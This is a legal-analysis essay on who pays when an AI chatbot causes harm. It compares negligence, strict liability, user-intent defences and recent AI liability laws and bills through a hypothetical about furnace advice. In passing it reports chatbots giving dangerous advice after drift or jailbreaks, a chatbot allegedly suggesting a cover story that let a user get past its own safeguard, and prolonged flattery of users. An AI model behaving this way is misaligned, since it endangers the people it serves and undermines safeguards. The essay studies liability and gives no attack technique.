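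A chatbot that volunteers a way to disable a furnace's safety switch appears to have malfunctioned. This is less obvious if it gives the same instructions to someone who seems to be a technician. The presumption would therefore often separate drift from attack without anyone having to decide what Howard was thinking. But an attacker can also make a chatbot say something outrageous, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption by proving that the user tricked it.

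Negligence law protects people against bodily injury, but imposes a duty to avoid causing emotional injury or financial loss only in narrow circumstances. This gap matters more to Colin's and Ruth's victims than to Joan. If a hidden app only tracks someone, that person might have no negligence claim against the developer, whatever the user intended. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

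### Should careful developers pay too?

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do either are liable for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In a later manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that negligence depends on identifying a precaution the defendant should have taken, so it doesn't cover failures that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Some failures caused by gradual drift may be of this kind.

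Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the product can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid remarked that people shouldn't play on a ground that can't be used without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI's answer relies on its testing. I think courts could therefore find a release negligent, though a judge may hesitate to let a jury decide that a widely used chatbot should never have gone on sale.

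The comparison with dynamite also fits only a few attacks. Courts generally apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use something dangerous, not to those who sell it, and the current Restatement excludes activities in common use. The rule might cover a model that can design a new pathogen if a legislature extended it that far, but it would be unlikely to cover a model that gives advice about furnaces.

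Weil proposes subsidising useful AI directly to address the problem of lost benefits. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the calculation in the medicine example, because the developer would still save $20,000 by refusing that question. Ramakrishnan points out that the government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer.

An online forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further than Weil and would hold whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, even under criminal law. One reader who supports the idea shares Rane's worry that a negligence rule can discourage companies from studying risks. Ramakrishnan has the same worry but thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because evidence that a company knew of the risks would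 still increase punitive damages. Another reader would make it illegal, for a time, to deploy a model that had committed a crime. A third objects that this penalty would amount to a ban on producing AI models, because it is "effectively impossible to make a model which can't be coerced". A rule limited to compensation wouldn't go that far, because a company can budget for a certain number of successful attacks, as shops do for theft.

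A developer can't budget for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm, and which can choose among three safety programmes. Because the developer can't lose more than it owns, a 1% risk of that harm costs it only $50 million on average under strict liability, while the expected harm is $2 billion.

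| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Expected total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

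A developer that cared only about money would stop at the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, it would still choose the basic one, which would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on these figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

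Neither of the following proposals depends on whether the person who caused the catastrophe was an attacker. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where companies can afford to pay, to reflect the larger disasters the companies risked. Courts could award these damages without finding malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan wants independent bodies to check companies' precautions before anything goes wrong.

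### What a user-intent defence would reward

Pearson's *Whodunit?* proposes a "negligence shield" for users. A user who was merely careless wouldn't be liable for what an AI system did, and the company that developed or marketed the system would pay instead. A claimant could overcome the shield by proving that the user was at least reckless. The shield would also fail if the user was an AI expert, had seen the same model do something similar before, or had chosen a system plainly designed to be dangerous.

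Pearson's main reason is that AI is new, opaque and hard for ordinary users to understand. A further argument is that companies can prevent accidents more easily than users can. A developer can learn which prompts cause trouble and block them, while a nervous user can only avoid anything unusual. This argument makes good sense for drift, because a developer can study it across millions of conversations but a user experiences it once.

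For attacks, Pearson compares developers to gun manufacturers and would not hold them liable for malicious or reckless use. Joan could then collect from the developer if Howard was careless, but if he noticed the danger and went ahead anyway, she could collect only from Howard, who has no money. Her compensation would depend, strangely, on the line between negligence and recklessness, which participants in Ginther and colleagues' experiments often drew in the wrong place.

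The shield also has a loophole. Pearson suggests that companies could make new users take a tutorial about AI's dangers, after which the users would know enough to lose their protection. Pearson hopes this would lead to more honest products, but it would also let a company shift the loss back to its users by showing them a short video. The video is unlikely to protect anyone from three weeks of flattery months later.

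Any defence based on intent gives companies a reason to portray victims and users as attackers, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Suppose the developer can raise the chance that jurors see an attack by 20 percentage points by hiring experts and searching Howard's old chats. Under strict liability with an intent defence, that increase is worth up to $200,000 in Joan's case, because the finding decides whether the developer owes $1,000,000 or nothing. Under negligence, it is worth $120,000 if finding an attack would lower a careless developer's share from 80% to 20%. It is worth nothing if the law allows no intent defence.

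The defence could also affect the product. In Adam Raine's case, ChatGPT allegedly suggested the cover story that OpenAI later called circumvention. A chatbot that suggests cover stories to its users has a weaker safeguard, but it also produces logs that look like attacks. A company could therefore benefit from the defence because its safeguard is weaker, even if it never planned this.

The defence also would not encourage developers to spend money on resisting jailbreaks. A $3 million filter that prevented ten attacks like Howard's would save the victims $10 million, but it would save the developer nothing if the defence covered all ten. Negligence law might still require the filter if a claimant could prove it was a reasonable precaution.

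The opposite worry is moral hazard, meaning that users might take more risks if developers always compensated victims. This objection seems weak in Howard's case, because he sleeps in the building he filled with gas, and a lawsuit does little to deter someone with no money. It is stronger for a business that uses AI output on its customers. The law can address that by letting the developer recover money from a user who can pay, without reducing the victim's award.

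### How laws and bills treat the user's fault

Of the five main measures, only California's is fully in operation. The European Union's new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two are bills.

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and took effect the following January. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity", so a company can still blame the user. The state Senate added that clarification by amendment, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Nguyen and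 colleagues' mock jurors also tended to shift blame to the user when they could no longer assign it to the AI.

Colorado's law covers automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. In discrimination cases, courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The law creates no new joint and several liability, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A developer owes nothing if the deployer used the system in a way that was not "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" (quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*). A legal challenge by xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

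Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts chatbots that nobody markets or intends for the decisions it regulates, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids using their output for those decisions. This exception is much more lenient towards developers than the ordinary law of misuse, under which they may have to pay for uses they forbade but could foresee. Colorado hasn't extended the exception to chatbot injuries, but if a legislature did, a rule against circumvention might become a complete defence.

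The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would set national liability standards for AI products. Senators introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse if the current Congress ends in January without passing it. The text on Congress.wiki covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and such misuse would include most simple tricks for bypassing safeguards. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that developers would be liable for such products even if they had taken "all possible care".

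The bill's "deployers" include people who use AI for personal purposes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would treat a deployer who intentionally misuses a system as a developer. Howard might then be liable alongside the company after his attack. This wouldn't help Joan, because Howard has no money, and it would hurt her only if a court reduced the company's share. The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive consumers' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

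The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) comes closest to strict liability with a user-fault defence. It would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a person did it. The rule applies only if that conduct was "neither intended nor a consequence of negligence" by the user or by a company that modified the system. Howard's carelessness could therefore end Joan's strict liability claim entirely, even in the drift case, if jurors thought it had helped to produce the chatbot's advice. This would be harsher than the old rule of contributory negligence, which barred people's claims because of their own carelessness rather than someone else's.

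An earlier version of the bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), protected only non-users and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt. It also excluded anything the user could reasonably have anticipated, so a developer's liability would have shrunk as its chatbot's faults became better known. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* records that the Senate version died in June 2025. In a press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly, Weil called the 2025 bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly", so even a leading advocate of strict liability has supported a bill that spares developers when the user was at fault.

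The 2026 bill, which went to the House Judiciary Committee that February, dropped those limits but in return would give developers an absolute defence, even to claims under existing law, if their system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Some injured people could end up with fewer rights than they have now. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) nonetheless opposed the bill, arguing that the original developer of a model can see little of how others use it. That argument is fair for a model that anyone can download but weak for ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own computers.

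The European directive treats software as a product and combines strict liability with a presumption of defect. A claimant has to show a defect but not carelessness. Courts judge the product by the safety people are entitled to expect, given how it can reasonably be expected to be used. Under the preamble, expected use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. That probably covers a teenager who accepts a cover story the chatbot suggested, but probably not a researcher who spends two months breaking the safeguard.

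A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. These rules would greatly help a family that can't get the full log. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so Ruth's husband could have a claim if the tracking made him ill.

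### Howard's two conversations under each rule

Suppose Joan lives in an American state with several liability, and that jurors who find the developer careless give it 20% of the fault for the attack and 80% for the drift. Suppose also that strict liability, where it applies, makes the developer pay the whole loss. Joan would collect the following amounts:

| Rule | Attack, careful developer | Attack, careless developer | Drift, careful developer | Drift, careless developer |
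|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $200,000 if she can prove carelessness | $0 | $800,000 if she can prove carelessness |
| Strict liability with a user-intent defence | $0 | $200,000 if she can prove carelessness | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Strict liability without that defence | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Presumption after a clear malfunction | $0 | $200,000 if she can prove carelessness | $0 if the developer can prove its care | $800,000 |

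Under the user-intent defence, the outcomes of the two conversations differ most when the developer was careful. Joan then gets full compensation or none depending on whether Howard lied, although she could control neither his honesty nor the chatbot. Strict liability without the defence always compensates her. But it also makes the developer pay when no reasonable safeguard could have stopped the attack, which gives the developer a reason to turn away real heating technicians.

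The presumption seems to me the best of the four for drift, because it helps Joan with her hardest task, proving what happened inside the company, and still lets a careful developer defend itself. It does little for her after the attack, because a careless developer would owe $200,000 and she would bear the $800,000 that Howard can't pay.

A legislature could close that gap by making any developer found at fault pay the user's share too. Nguyen and colleagues propose this for unintentional harm, and the European directive does it for defective products. Joan would then collect $1,000,000 from a careless developer in both cases, and the developer would gain nothing by persuading jurors that Howard was an attacker. If Howard sued over his own injuries, his lie could still reduce his award.
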